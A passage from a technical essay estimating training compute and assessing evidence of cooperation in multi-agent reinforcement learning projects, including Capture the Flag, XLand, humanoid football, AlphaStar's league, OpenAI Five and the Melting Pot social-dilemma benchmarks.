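The evolved rewards added more than the population alone did, but evolving them requires a population. The largest gain came from a change to the network's design, which required no additional agents or games. The full agent has one LSTM that updates at every step and another that updates only once every 5 to 20 steps, which helps it remember and act consistently. Good navigation also raises the test score, so the rise from 9 to 37 should not be credited entirely to better cooperation.

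These comparisons give each agent the same amount of experience, but they don't equalize total compute. A self-play run trains one network and needs about a thirtieth of the population's compute. A fairer comparison would be between the population and the best of 30 self-play runs with different settings and rewards, which the preprint does not report.

Comparing the five versions took additional compute. Three of them used a population, and the researchers ran every version on both indoor and outdoor maps. If all six population runs went to full length, together they took 3.6 × 10¹¹ agent steps, six times as many as a single population.

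Later DeepMind projects built on this method. AlphaStar's league, for example, is a variant of population training in which some agents are trained only to expose the weaknesses of others.

### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) extends population-based training from one game to many. Its agents play in XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates both the maps and the rules. Each player's goal is a combination of simple conditions, such as "the yellow pyramid is near the yellow sphere".

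This lets the researchers measure how cooperative a game is. They list every combination of facts that rewards at least one player, then calculate the share that rewards every player. The score is 1 when two players have the same goal and 0 in hide-and-seek, where one player's success is the other's failure. If one player wants to hold a sphere and the other wants to stand near a pyramid, three combinations reward at least one player and one of those rewards both, so the score is 1/3.

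DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes three layers of training. Reinforcement learning improved each agent, population-based training adjusted which tasks the agents received, and each new generation learned partly from the one before it. The paper reports that every agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion steps, a hundred times as many as an FTW agent.

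The article's chart of the final generation's progress ends at 152 billion steps rather than 200 billion, without an explanation for the gap. The larger number may include steps inherited from earlier generations. The article's figure of 700,000 games counts different games, not matches played. If a step in XLand needs the same 80 million FLOP as in the Capture the Flag estimate, 200 billion steps come to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a single agent, more than three times the estimate for the entire FTW population. A larger network would raise the total further.

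The evidence of teamwork is weak for such a large budget, although the aim was general ability rather than cooperation. DeepMind tested the agents on social dilemmas they had not trained on, including "chicken", in which each player gains by refusing to give way but both do badly if neither gives way. As training progressed, agents cooperated more when they played with copies of themselves. DeepMind cautions that the behaviors it saw often looked accidental, though they occurred consistently. Cooperation with a copy is also weak evidence of how an agent would treat a partner with different habits.

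### Humanoid football

Teamwork is easier to measure in football. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever et al., 2021) trained populations of 16 players for two-against-two matches. Each player controls a simulated human body with 56 joint movements, so it has to learn to run and kick before it can pass.

The training had three stages. A network first learned to imitate 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement. Separate populations then practiced four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. The drills took 1.75 × 10¹⁰ steps in total. Finally, the players spent 8 × 10¹⁰ environment steps, or six weeks, on full matches, while a penalty kept their movements close to what they had learned in the drills.

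An environment step here lasts 30 milliseconds, but Liu and colleagues don't specify whether 8 × 10¹⁰ is the total for the population or the count for each player. If it is the population total, four players on the field would mean 3.2 × 10¹¹ agent steps. If each of the 16 players took 8 × 10¹⁰ steps, the total would be 1.3 × 10¹². These totals are 5 and 21 times the FTW population's. The number of processes running matches, 4,096, doesn't show which reading is correct, because each process would have run slower than real time under either one.

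The hardware sets an upper limit on the compute used for learning. The learners ran on 16 cores of TPU-v2, a Google chip with a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per core. Six weeks at full speed would be 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 30% utilization would give 4 × 10²⁰. These figures leave out another 128 servers, which ran the networks during matches. Liu and colleagues trained 12 populations, three for each of four versions of the method.

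Teamwork declined during the first 24 hours of training, or 1.5 × 10⁹ steps, as the players learned to run and get up after a fall and both teammates chased the ball. It then improved as they began to divide the work. By the end, when one player was within two meters of the ball, the teammate stayed out of that area more than 85% of the time, often running upfield to receive a pass. About 6% of touches were passes, and 40% of those traveled more than 10 meters. In a staged test, however, players kicked toward their teammate's side of the field only 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

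Liu and colleagues attribute this coordination to competitive pressure, since no reward directly encouraged it. But one of their rewards may have helped. Only the teammate closest to the ball earned a bonus for moving toward it, so the other had less reason to chase it.

Adding explicit rewards for teamwork did not help. In one version, players that earned extra reward for kicking toward a teammate and for spreading out played worse overall, and the ball moved toward the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Liu and colleagues suspect that 16 agents were too few for the outer loop to balance so many rewards at once. If so, each additional reward left for evolution to tune may require a larger population, and compute use grows with every agent added.

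## AlphaStar's league and OpenAI Five

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of top human players in the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five did the same in the team game Dota 2. Each used very roughly 10²³ FLOP, hundreds of times the highest estimate for hide-and-seek. OpenAI Five's agents played as a team. AlphaStar's agents always played one against one, but the training program gave them different roles in a shared pool called a league.

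### Starting from human games

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent that starts with random actions has little hope of discovering a good strategy. To learn to use aircraft, for example, it has to build and fly them effectively over thousands of steps, and its first clumsy attempts only make it lose.

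AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. Its networks learned to predict the next human action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then in 16,000 games won by much stronger players. At about ten minutes a game, with two players in each, the larger set contains about 37 years of human play. The agents trained this way already ranked above 84% of human players.

Human data also shaped the reinforcement learning that followed. Training penalized agents when their choices drifted away from those of the imitating agent, and the main agents sometimes received extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game. In smaller test runs of 10¹⁰ steps, agents with all of this help reached a rating of 1,540. Agents without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" bot. AlphaStar's compute total is therefore not a measure of the compute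 needed to learn StarCraft without human data.

### Three roles

Self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier strategies. In the test runs, plain self-play produced a strong agent (1,519), but its lowest win rate against its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% when half the games were against past versions.

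The league kept frozen copies of its agents as opponents, almost 900 by the end. Twelve agents were learning at any time, in three roles:

| Role | Number | Opponents | When the program saves a copy | Reset to the imitating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per playable race | Current main agents and the whole league | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Main agents only, current or past | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
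| League exploiter | 6, two per race | The whole league | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after every save |

When an agent plays against the league, the program usually favors the opponents that the agent beats least often. An opponent that the agent beats with probability x gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where p sets how strongly the program favors hard opponents. If p is 2, an opponent the agent beats 30% of the time has a weight of 0.49 and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent meets the harder opponent 49 times as often.

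Only the three main agents played against people in the final evaluation. The other nine were trained to find weaknesses, and since every agent had the same hardware, they used three-quarters of the compute. Zhang and colleagues note that the extra roles significantly increase the compute needed for training.

The exploiters made the main agents stronger. In the test runs, main agents trained without exploiters had a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's rating formula, the total gain of 284 points means winning about two games in three. The step limit probably applied to each agent separately, so the larger leagues would also have used more compute.

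It is less clear whether the main exploiters justified their share of the compute. Their results against the main agents got worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft league with one main agent and eight exploiters, concludes from the same trend that exploiters that rarely catch up waste compute that could be used elsewhere. Both readings may be right, since an exploiter could be useful early in training and then fall too far behind to help the main agents improve much.

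### Roles without teamwork

AlphaStar's matches were zero-sum, with a main reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no agent was rewarded for another's success. A main exploiter helped the main agents by beating them, but its reward didn't depend on whether they improved.

The researchers also assigned the roles, through the rules for choosing opponents, saving copies and resetting agents. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, two hiders learned to fetch separate boxes without being told to. The league's agents did develop a variety of strategies on their own. The exploiters quickly tried many combinations of military units, while the main agents changed more slowly. The league is good evidence that a population with specialized opponents produces more robust players, but not evidence of cooperation.

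The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. They were already in the top 0.5% after 27 of the 44 days of training, so almost 40% of the league's compute went into the last 0.3 percentage points.

### Chips or boards

Vinyals and colleagues report that each of the twelve agents trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. "TPU" can mean either a single chip, with a peak of about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or a board that holds four of them. At 33% utilization, the two readings give:

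- 12 agents × 32 chips × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3.8 million seconds × 0.33 = 5.9 × 10²² FLOP
- the same with 32 boards, each with four chips = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A calculation in the discussion under *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a forum post about the growth of AI training runs, assumed boards rather than chips and a slightly lower peak speed, and got 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Another commenter replied that this had mixed up chips and boards, and that the correct figure was 6 × 10²² FLOP.

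The paper's description of its infrastructure supports the original calculation. Each agent used 128 cores to choose actions, spread across 16 eight-core devices, and another 128 for its learner, for a total of 256. A third-generation TPU chip has two cores, so each agent used 128 chips, or 32 boards. The supposed correction undercounts the hardware by a factor of four.

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating AlphaStar's training would cost about $3.2 million, excluding evaluation and the search for good settings. It prices each of the 32 units as an eight-core device at $8 an hour, which matches the hardware, although it incorrectly calls the units chips.

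An older estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which also appears in the forum discussion, is for the preliminary AlphaStar that played two professionals in December 2018. It is based on 600 agents training at the same time for 14 days, but most of them were probably frozen copies, which need no further training. The same mistake with the final league, counting almost 900 players instead of 12 learning agents, would inflate the total about 75 times.

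### How busy the TPUs were

The 33% utilization is a guess, and it matters nearly as much as the number of chips:

| Hardware per agent | 10% utilization | 33% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chips (misreading) | 1.8 × 10²² | 5.9 × 10²² | 9.0 × 10²² |
| 32 boards | 7.2 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |

If the boards ran at about 8% of their peak speed, the "corrected" figure of 6 × 10²² would be right by accident.

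Counting operations suggests that 33% utilization may be too high. Each learner processed about 50,000 agent steps per second, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps over 44 days. With 139 million weights and 6 FLOP per weight per step, learning would take 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for all twelve agents. The learners made up half of the hardware, so at 33% utilization they would have done 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 60 times as much.

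The parameter rule undercounts the arithmetic because AlphaStar's network applies the same weights to every unit in view and also processes a map. That explains some of that gap, but it's hard to know whether it explains a factor of 60. The other half of the hardware only chose actions, which needs less arithmetic than learning, so those TPUs may well have been less heavily used. A total of 2 × 10²³ FLOP is a fair estimate based on the hardware, but more likely to be too high than too low.

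The learner used each recorded step twice. If the 50,000 steps per second include this reuse, each agent had about 9.5 × 10¹⁰ distinct steps of experience. AlphaStar acted about every 370 milliseconds on average, so this would be roughly 1,100 years of play per agent, compared with the 37 years of human play it started from. The whole league would have played on the order of 700 million matches. *TStarBot-X* reports 25.7 million matches over 57 days.

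### Five heroes with one policy

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero. Berner and colleagues limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and left some decisions, such as which items to buy, to hand-written scripts.

OpenAI Five controls its five heroes with five copies of one 159-million-parameter network, and each copy has its own memory. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see, so the copies receive almost the same observations. A pooling step also passes part of each copy's processed information to the other four. Coordination was therefore easier than in Capture the Flag, where teammates did not share their views.

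### Team spirit

The agents earned rewards for events that human players consider good or bad. A win was worth 5 to every hero on the team. Other rewards went only to the hero responsible, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold gained and −1 for dying. A setting called team spirit, written τ, then mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average:

**hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average**

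At τ = 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1, all five share the team's reward equally. Changing τ affects only how the reward is divided, not the team's total.

Suppose a hero can either take 100 gold, worth 0.6 in reward, or leave it for a teammate. The team average is 0.12 in both cases, so taking the gold earns the hero an extra (1 − τ) × 0.6, where τ is team spirit. This extra reward is 0.42 when τ is 0.3, 0.12 when τ is 0.8, and zero when τ is 1. If the gold would help the team more in the teammate's hands, a low team spirit still gives the hero a reason to take it, as in a social dilemma, but full team spirit removes this conflict.

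The researchers wanted heroes that put the team first, but they started OpenAI Five with a "team spirit" of 0.3 and gradually raised it to 1, the level at which heroes share all rewards for individual events. At 1, teammates earn four-fifths of the individual-event rewards a hero receives, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. In small-scale tests, a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was fastest by the end. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later in training, but the tests ended too early to show this. On this evidence, starting with a low team spirit was a way to save compute while the agents learned basic skills.

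The team spirit setting could also affect which strategies were safe to learn. A powerful item called Divine Rapier drops to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. OpenAI Five got access to it only after team spirit had reached 1, and it caused no trouble. In a later run, which included the item while rewards were still partly individual, the agents got worse as they began to use it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too unpredictable because it could change hands so suddenly, but they did not test this.

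### Signs of teamwork

At one stage, all five heroes tended to walk down a single lane together and fight whatever they met. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The researchers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalized them for leaving, although later testing showed that this made little difference. As training continued, the team learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and to avoid fights when it was behind.

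The best evidence of coordination comes from small networks that researchers trained to predict, from each hero's memory, whether it would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In a game against the world champions, the predicted probability sometimes rose for all five heroes before a joint attack. At other times, the networks predicted that one or two heroes would not take part, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. These predictions show that each hero's memory held information about what it would do next, but they can't show whether the heroes had agreed on a plan.

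Some coordination appeared even without the detailed rewards. In a small run that rewarded agents only for winning or losing, they learned much more slowly and played the early game less well, but still consistently beat a scripted opponent and coordinated their fights late in the game.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The public then played 7,257 games against it and won 42. The OpenAI Five paper reports no games with people and agents on the same team, so its results don't show how well the agents would work with an unfamiliar partner. The Capture the Flag tournaments tested this with teams that mixed people and agents.

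### What OpenAI Five used

Berner and colleagues report that training OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, by the time of the match against Team OG. They used a software tool to count the operations in each learning update, then multiplied by the number of updates and GPUs, so the figure doesn't depend on an assumed GPU utilization rate. It excludes the compute used to choose actions. Adding a third for that gives roughly 8.9 × 10²² FLOP.

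Whether AlphaStar used more compute than OpenAI Five depends largely on the TPU hardware assumed for AlphaStar. With the misread figure of 5.9 × 10²², the two are nearly equal. With the correct hardware and 33% utilization, AlphaStar's total is two to three times OpenAI Five's, including action selection for both. At 10% utilization, OpenAI Five used slightly more.

The 770 petaflop/s-days also reflect how the project developed. Over ten months, the researchers changed the network, the rewards and the version of the game more than twenty times. To avoid restarting training, they used a method they call surgery, which transfers a trained network's skills into an altered one. For example, when they added an observation, they initially gave it weights of zero, so the agent's behavior stayed the same until training adjusted those weights.

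### The rerun

Once the design was final, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch with no changes along the way. This run, called Rerun, took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of the original compute. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Its team spirit never rose above 0.8, so full reward sharing wasn't needed for that level of play.

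Training the agent with a known recipe takes 150 petaflop/s-days, as in Rerun. OpenAI Five's total of 770 includes much of the compute used to find that recipe, but not the small experiments or the training that the team discarded before its last restart. Surgery still saved compute during development. Twenty full runs at Rerun's size would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times as much as OpenAI Five used, though the team would probably have made fewer changes if each one had meant starting over.

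Rerun also allows a check of the parameter formula. Its training ran for about 56,000 rounds of 32 updates, with 983,040 timesteps per update and five heroes per timestep, or 8.8 × 10¹² agent steps in total. At 6 FLOP per step for each of 159 million parameters, that gives 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 97 petaflop/s-days, about two-thirds of the reported figure. Most of the rest probably comes from applying the same weights repeatedly, since the network processes up to 189 units on the map. Without the factor of five for heroes, the estimate would be only 19 petaflop/s-days.

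Each timestep lasts 0.133 seconds, so Rerun learned from about 7,400 years of play by a five-hero team. The paper doesn't give a figure for OpenAI Five, but at the same compute per year of play it would be about 38,000 years, and probably more, because the network was much smaller during the first two months.

### The processors that ran the game

Rerun's games ran on 51,200 CPUs for the 55 days of training, a total of about 7,700 CPU-years, or roughly one CPU-year for every year of play. OpenAI Five used between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs at different times during its 180 days of training, which would be 39,000 to 85,000 CPU-years.

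The FLOP totals include none of this. If each CPU could perform 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second and reached 17% of that, the utilization OpenAI assumed for CPUs in 2018, Rerun's games would add about 24 petaflop/s-days to the 150 for learning. The simulation is therefore a small addition in FLOP, despite its large share of the cost. AlphaStar's FLOP total also leaves out simulation. Its twelve agents needed the equivalent of about 50,000 processor cores to run StarCraft, or some 6,000 core-years over 44 days.

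The researchers gave OpenAI Five about 16,000 numbers describing the game rather than screen images, partly because rendering every frame would have multiplied the compute needed for the project many times over.

### Paying for speed

Some of the compute shortened training without making the agent better. Early in training, a batch eight times larger reached the same skill about 2.5 times faster, but it used about eight times as much computing power, so the total compute was roughly three times higher. Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. They think larger batches become more efficient later in training, so using the smaller batch for the whole run would probably have reduced total compute by less than a factor of three.

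Reusing data did not help either. In Dota 2, learning from each step two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it about six times left the agents barely able to play, so Berner and colleagues had to keep running new games. The hide-and-seek agents used the same learning algorithm and still reached all six stages while using each step at least 12 times.

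## Social dilemmas and the Melting Pot agents

In hide-and-seek, Capture the Flag and Dota 2, an agent that helped its team usually raised its own reward too. DeepMind has also trained agents in social dilemmas, where an agent must give up some of its own reward to help the group. These experiments used roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per agent, less than a tenth of the estimate for one Capture the Flag agent. The agents rarely cooperated unless the researchers changed the reward or the map.

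### Clean Up

One of the most common test games is Clean Up. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which seven players share a map with an orchard and a river. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick and no reward for anything else. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate and slows the growth of apples, which stops completely above a certain pollution level. Players can remove pollution only from the water just in front of them, so a player who cleans has to leave the orchard and earns nothing in the meantime. Players can also "zap" one another, which takes the target out of the game for 50 of the episode's 1,000 steps.

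All the players depend on a clean river, but only those in the orchard collect apples. Two cleaners are usually enough, so once two others are at the river, a player earns more by harvesting than by joining them. If all seven players leave the cleaning to someone else, nobody gets any apples.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used an earlier version with five players. They also give a formal test for a sequential social dilemma, meaning one that plays out over many steps instead of a single choice. Here "defecting" means taking the selfish option:

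- Players do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.
- A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many others do (greed), or in both cases.

Nobody can work out these payoffs by hand for a game like Clean Up, so Hughes and colleagues measured them with trained agents. They removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced them to free-ride, and gave the rest a small group reward to make them cooperate. The measured payoffs met the conditions for a social dilemma.

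Timing makes the problem harder. A player who stays in the orchard gets apples immediately, while the damage from a dirty river comes later and falls on everyone. A learning agent has no reason to clean until it connects staying in the orchard with that later damage.

### Earlier experiments

In *Wolfpack*, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. How cooperatively the agents learned to hunt depended on that distance and on the size of the group bonus. The payoffs between the learned policies matched three classic dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the settings.

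In 2017, Perolat and colleagues studied a shared orchard that Leibo and colleagues later adapted for Melting Pot. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch that the players strip bare never regrows. In the Melting Pot version, an apple regrows in an empty spot with a 2.5% chance per step if there are at least three apples around it, a 0.1% chance if there is one, and no chance if there are none. A lone player has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over, but in a group, each player has a reason to take it before someone else does.

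Selfish agents in an open field learned to strip the apple patches. On maps with walled areas, agents that got inside learned to zap intruders in the corridor and then harvested sustainably. They were still maximizing only their own reward, but restraint now increased it because they could count on the future apples.

Hughes and colleagues changed the reward instead. They borrowed a model from behavioral economics called inequity aversion, in which people dislike being behind others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike being ahead:

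**agent's reward = own reward − α × (average amount others are ahead) − β × (average amount the agent is ahead)**

The averages cover all the other players. They use recent rewards because players rarely pick apples at the same moment. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five players has recently earned 10 and the other four have earned 2 each. The leader is 8 ahead of each of them, so it loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Each of the others is 8 behind one player and level with three, an average of 2, so it loses 5 × 2 = 10.

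The two penalties, loosely called envy (α) and guilt (β), worked in different games. In Clean Up, two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to clean consistently, and the group collected far more apples. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, a version of the shared orchard, one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples by fining the others. Each fine takes 1 reward from the agent and 50 from its target, so the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

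The penalties probably worked because they arrived early. When the researchers delayed them, the benefit disappeared, which fits the idea that selfish agents fail partly because they can't connect their harvesting to later shortages. However, other agents could easily exploit the guilty agents, which maintained cooperation only when most of the group was guilty too.

Each of the five agents learned from 24 copies of itself playing in parallel games, but the text gives no total number of steps, so a FLOP estimate would be guesswork.

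Another approach, proposed in 2019, is a social influence reward, which an agent receives when its action changes what the others do, compared with what they would probably have done otherwise. This reward favors cooperation only where helpful actions also influence the other agents.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that always train together can learn behavior that works only within their own group. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, measures how well agents perform with partners they did not train with. It has 21 games and over 80 test scenarios, each of which combines a game with a "background population" of previously trained bots.

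The agents first train with one another in the game, without access to the bots. They then stop learning and play the scenarios. Their score is their average reward, excluding the bots' rewards.

In some Clean Up scenarios the tested agents are a minority. For example, three of them join four bots that clean almost all the time, and the agents score highest by eating. In other scenarios they are the majority, as when four of them join three bots that never clean. Some bots alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. Others clean only while one or two other players are cleaning, so the tested agents have to start cleaning and keep at it.

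A final test fills all seven places with copies of a single agent. An agent that always free rides does badly because nobody cleans, and so does one that only cleans, because nobody eats. In the other scenarios, Melting Pot picks the tested agents at random, so a group that relies on one agent to clean may have to play without it. Agents therefore do best if they can take on whatever job needs doing.

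### A billion steps per agent

Leibo and colleagues trained every agent for 10⁹ steps and ran each version of their learning algorithms once per game. Each player was a separate agent with its own network, and all took part in every training episode. A run of Clean Up, which has seven players, therefore had 10⁹ environment steps, or a million episodes, and 7 × 10⁹ agent steps.

Assuming an average of eight players per game, 21 games total about 1.7 × 10¹¹ agent steps. Counting the players in each game instead gives 187 agents and 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps, if the two chemistry games have eight players each.

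The paper reports no FLOP total, but it describes the network layer by layer. Each agent sees an image of 88 × 88 pixels in three colors:

| Layer | Weights | Multiply-adds per forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution: 16 filters, 8 × 8, stride 8 | 3,072 | 0.37 million |
| Second convolution: 32 filters, 4 × 4, stride 1 | 8,192 | 0.52–0.99 million |
| Two fully connected layers of 64 units | 0.14–0.25 million | 0.14–0.25 million |
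| LSTM with 128 units | 0.10 million | 0.10 million |
| Total | 0.25–0.36 million | 1.1–1.7 million |

The values are ranges because the paper doesn't specify whether the second convolution shrinks the image at its edges. A forward pass takes 2.3 to 3.4 million FLOP. The convolutions make this nearly five times what the parameter rule would give.

If the learner uses each step once, acting and learning together take four times as much compute as acting alone, or 9 to 14 million FLOP per agent step. Training one agent then takes 0.9 to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and one Clean Up run takes 6 to 10 × 10¹⁶. All 21 games take 1.7 to 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.02 to 0.03 petaflop/s-days, which is between a third and just over half of the estimate for the Capture the Flag population. These figures leave out an extra training task that improved the agents' memory, and one of the three algorithms used a somewhat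 larger network.

The researchers tested A3C, a long-established algorithm; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish and a shared-reward version of each, except in zero-sum games, where they trained only the selfish version because the group's total reward is always zero. This comes to roughly a thousand agents and 10¹⁹ FLOP for the whole comparison. They also trained the background bots and "exploiters", agents that trained directly in a test scenario for up to 10⁹ steps to show what score was possible.

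### What the agents learned

In Clean Up, only the shared-reward agents did significantly better than agents that acted at random. The table gives the average number of apples per tested agent in an episode:

| Algorithm and reward | With training partners | With three free riders | With copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A3C, shared | 36.9 | 3.5 | 20.9 |
| OPRE, selfish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
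| OPRE, shared | 72.8 | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| V-MPO, shared | 188.6 | 28.4 | 13.5 |

Random agents got 0.1 apples with partners like themselves, so a billion steps of selfish training brought no improvement over random behavior. The best shared-reward agents collected 188.6 apples each with their training partners but only 13.5 with copies of themselves, probably because some had learned to clean and others to eat, and neither type could do both. Each algorithm was run only once, so the differences between them may be partly luck.

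In the open version of the shared orchard, selfish agents collected about 16 apples each, fewer than the 30 collected by agents that acted at random. Shared-reward agents collected 51 to 66. The shared-reward V-MPO agents still outscored the selfish ones when two greedy bots joined them (24.5 to 16.2), but fell behind when six did (13.4 to 15.9).

Across the whole suite, the shared-reward agents did worse on average. One reason is that they struggled to tell which of their own actions had helped, as agents with full team spirit did in Dota 2. In the extreme case, an agent does nothing and is still rewarded for its teammates' work, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem.

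Another reason is that these agents had only ever met cooperative partners. In the stag hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 4 each, a player who chooses "hare" always gets 2, and a player who chooses "stag" against "hare" gets nothing. OPRE agents with a shared reward scored 41.6 with their training partners, compared with 29.5 for selfish agents. Among bots that mostly chose "hare", they scored only 2.4, while the selfish agents scored 26.4.

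Some scenarios reward exploitation, so the lower average does not mean that shared rewards made agents less cooperative. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single tested agent joins seven bots that always cooperate, and the designers describe exploiting them as the rational objective. Selfish A3C agents scored 30.9 in this scenario, while shared-reward A3C agents scored 5.7. The bots usually earned more when they played with shared-reward agents.

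No agent learned Collaborative Cooking, in which players prepare dishes together. In one version a counter divides the kitchen, so no player can finish a recipe alone. Every algorithm scored zero with its training partners, with or without a shared reward.

### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. It kept the budget of 10⁹ steps per agent but ran each algorithm three times on every game. With an average of five to eight agents per game, each algorithm would have trained 750 to 1,200 agents, using about 0.7 to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the networks were the same size.

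In Clean Up, shared-reward agents were again the only ones to do significantly better than random, so the 2021 finding was not due to chance in single runs. Shared rewards also gave the best results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and two versions of the shared orchard, although selfish agents still did better overall. Scores in Collaborative Cooking stayed close to random.

V-MPO performed best in 2021, but an updated version of A3C came first in the later release. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because the update added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021. Small design differences can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Neither release tuned its agents for the best possible scores.

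Some published scores make the agents' behavior look better than it was. Melting Pot converts rewards to a scale that usually runs from the random agent at 0 to the exploiter at 1. In Coins, a game where players can take each other's coins, random play does so badly that every trained agent gets a high score. When the researchers watched the games, they found that none of the agents had learned to cooperate.

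### Reward or training time

The comparison in Clean Up is fairly well controlled, because the selfish and shared-reward agents had the same networks, algorithms and number of training steps. Changing the reward was enough to get cooperation started within a billion steps. This doesn't rule out selfish agents learning to clean if they trained for longer.

The open orchard gives a stronger reason to doubt that more training steps would help. Selfish training made the agents better at picking apples, but the group ended up with about half as many as agents acting at random. More of the same training would probably not fix this, because an agent that holds back alone just leaves more apples for the others.

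Restraint doesn't always require a shared reward. In the closed version of the orchard, where one player can defend a room, selfish V-MPO agents collected 99 apples each, while shared-reward agents collected only 26. Restraint in these games depends on whether the agent itself benefits from it, which can result from either walls or a change to the reward.

There is also evidence that a billion steps was too few, or at least that the agents were far from the best possible play. In Clean Up, three exploiters trained alongside four cleaning bots collected 723 apples each, or nearly 2,170 in total. The seven A3C agents collected only 258 between them, and the seven best shared-reward agents collected 1,320. Sharing rewards removed the conflict between those agents' rewards, but they still had a lot to learn about dividing the work.

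Collaborative Cooking is the clearest evidence that conflicting rewards can't be the whole problem, because sharing rewards made no difference there. The agents probably never completed enough dishes by chance to learn from them. The task was learnable, since the background bots also learned by reinforcement learning, and they cooked so well that a partner acting at random scored 199. The bots may have learned because they were rewarded for intermediate steps, a method the designers often used to train bots.

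A billion steps is also few compared with hide-and-seek, where even the first forts took six billion, although the games differ too much for a direct comparison.

The agents' short planning horizon may have been another obstacle. Melting Pot's agents value a reward 1% less for every step they have to wait, so an apple 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of an immediate one, and an apple 250 steps away only 0.08. Cleaning the river brings rewards slowly, so this discount, which longer training would not remove, could discourage cleaning even in an agent that had learned its consequences.

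Training selfish agents for a hundred times longer would test the explanations directly. For Clean Up, that would take 6 to 10 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the lowest estimate for reaching ramp defense in hide-and-seek. If the agents still collected nothing, lack of training would be a much less plausible explanation. At least one later project, *RPM* (2022), trained for less time. It used 200 million frames on six Melting Pot games, a fifth of the original budget if a frame is an environment step.

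### The contest and later work

In a later Melting Pot contest, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 scenarios they had not seen. The average entry scored about 1.2 on a scale where 1 is the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline. This may not show progress in learning, because the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to each game, which requires no training.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the high-scoring entries were good at cooperating. The organizers had labeled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each entry was to have each ability, and how well it did when a scenario required none of them.

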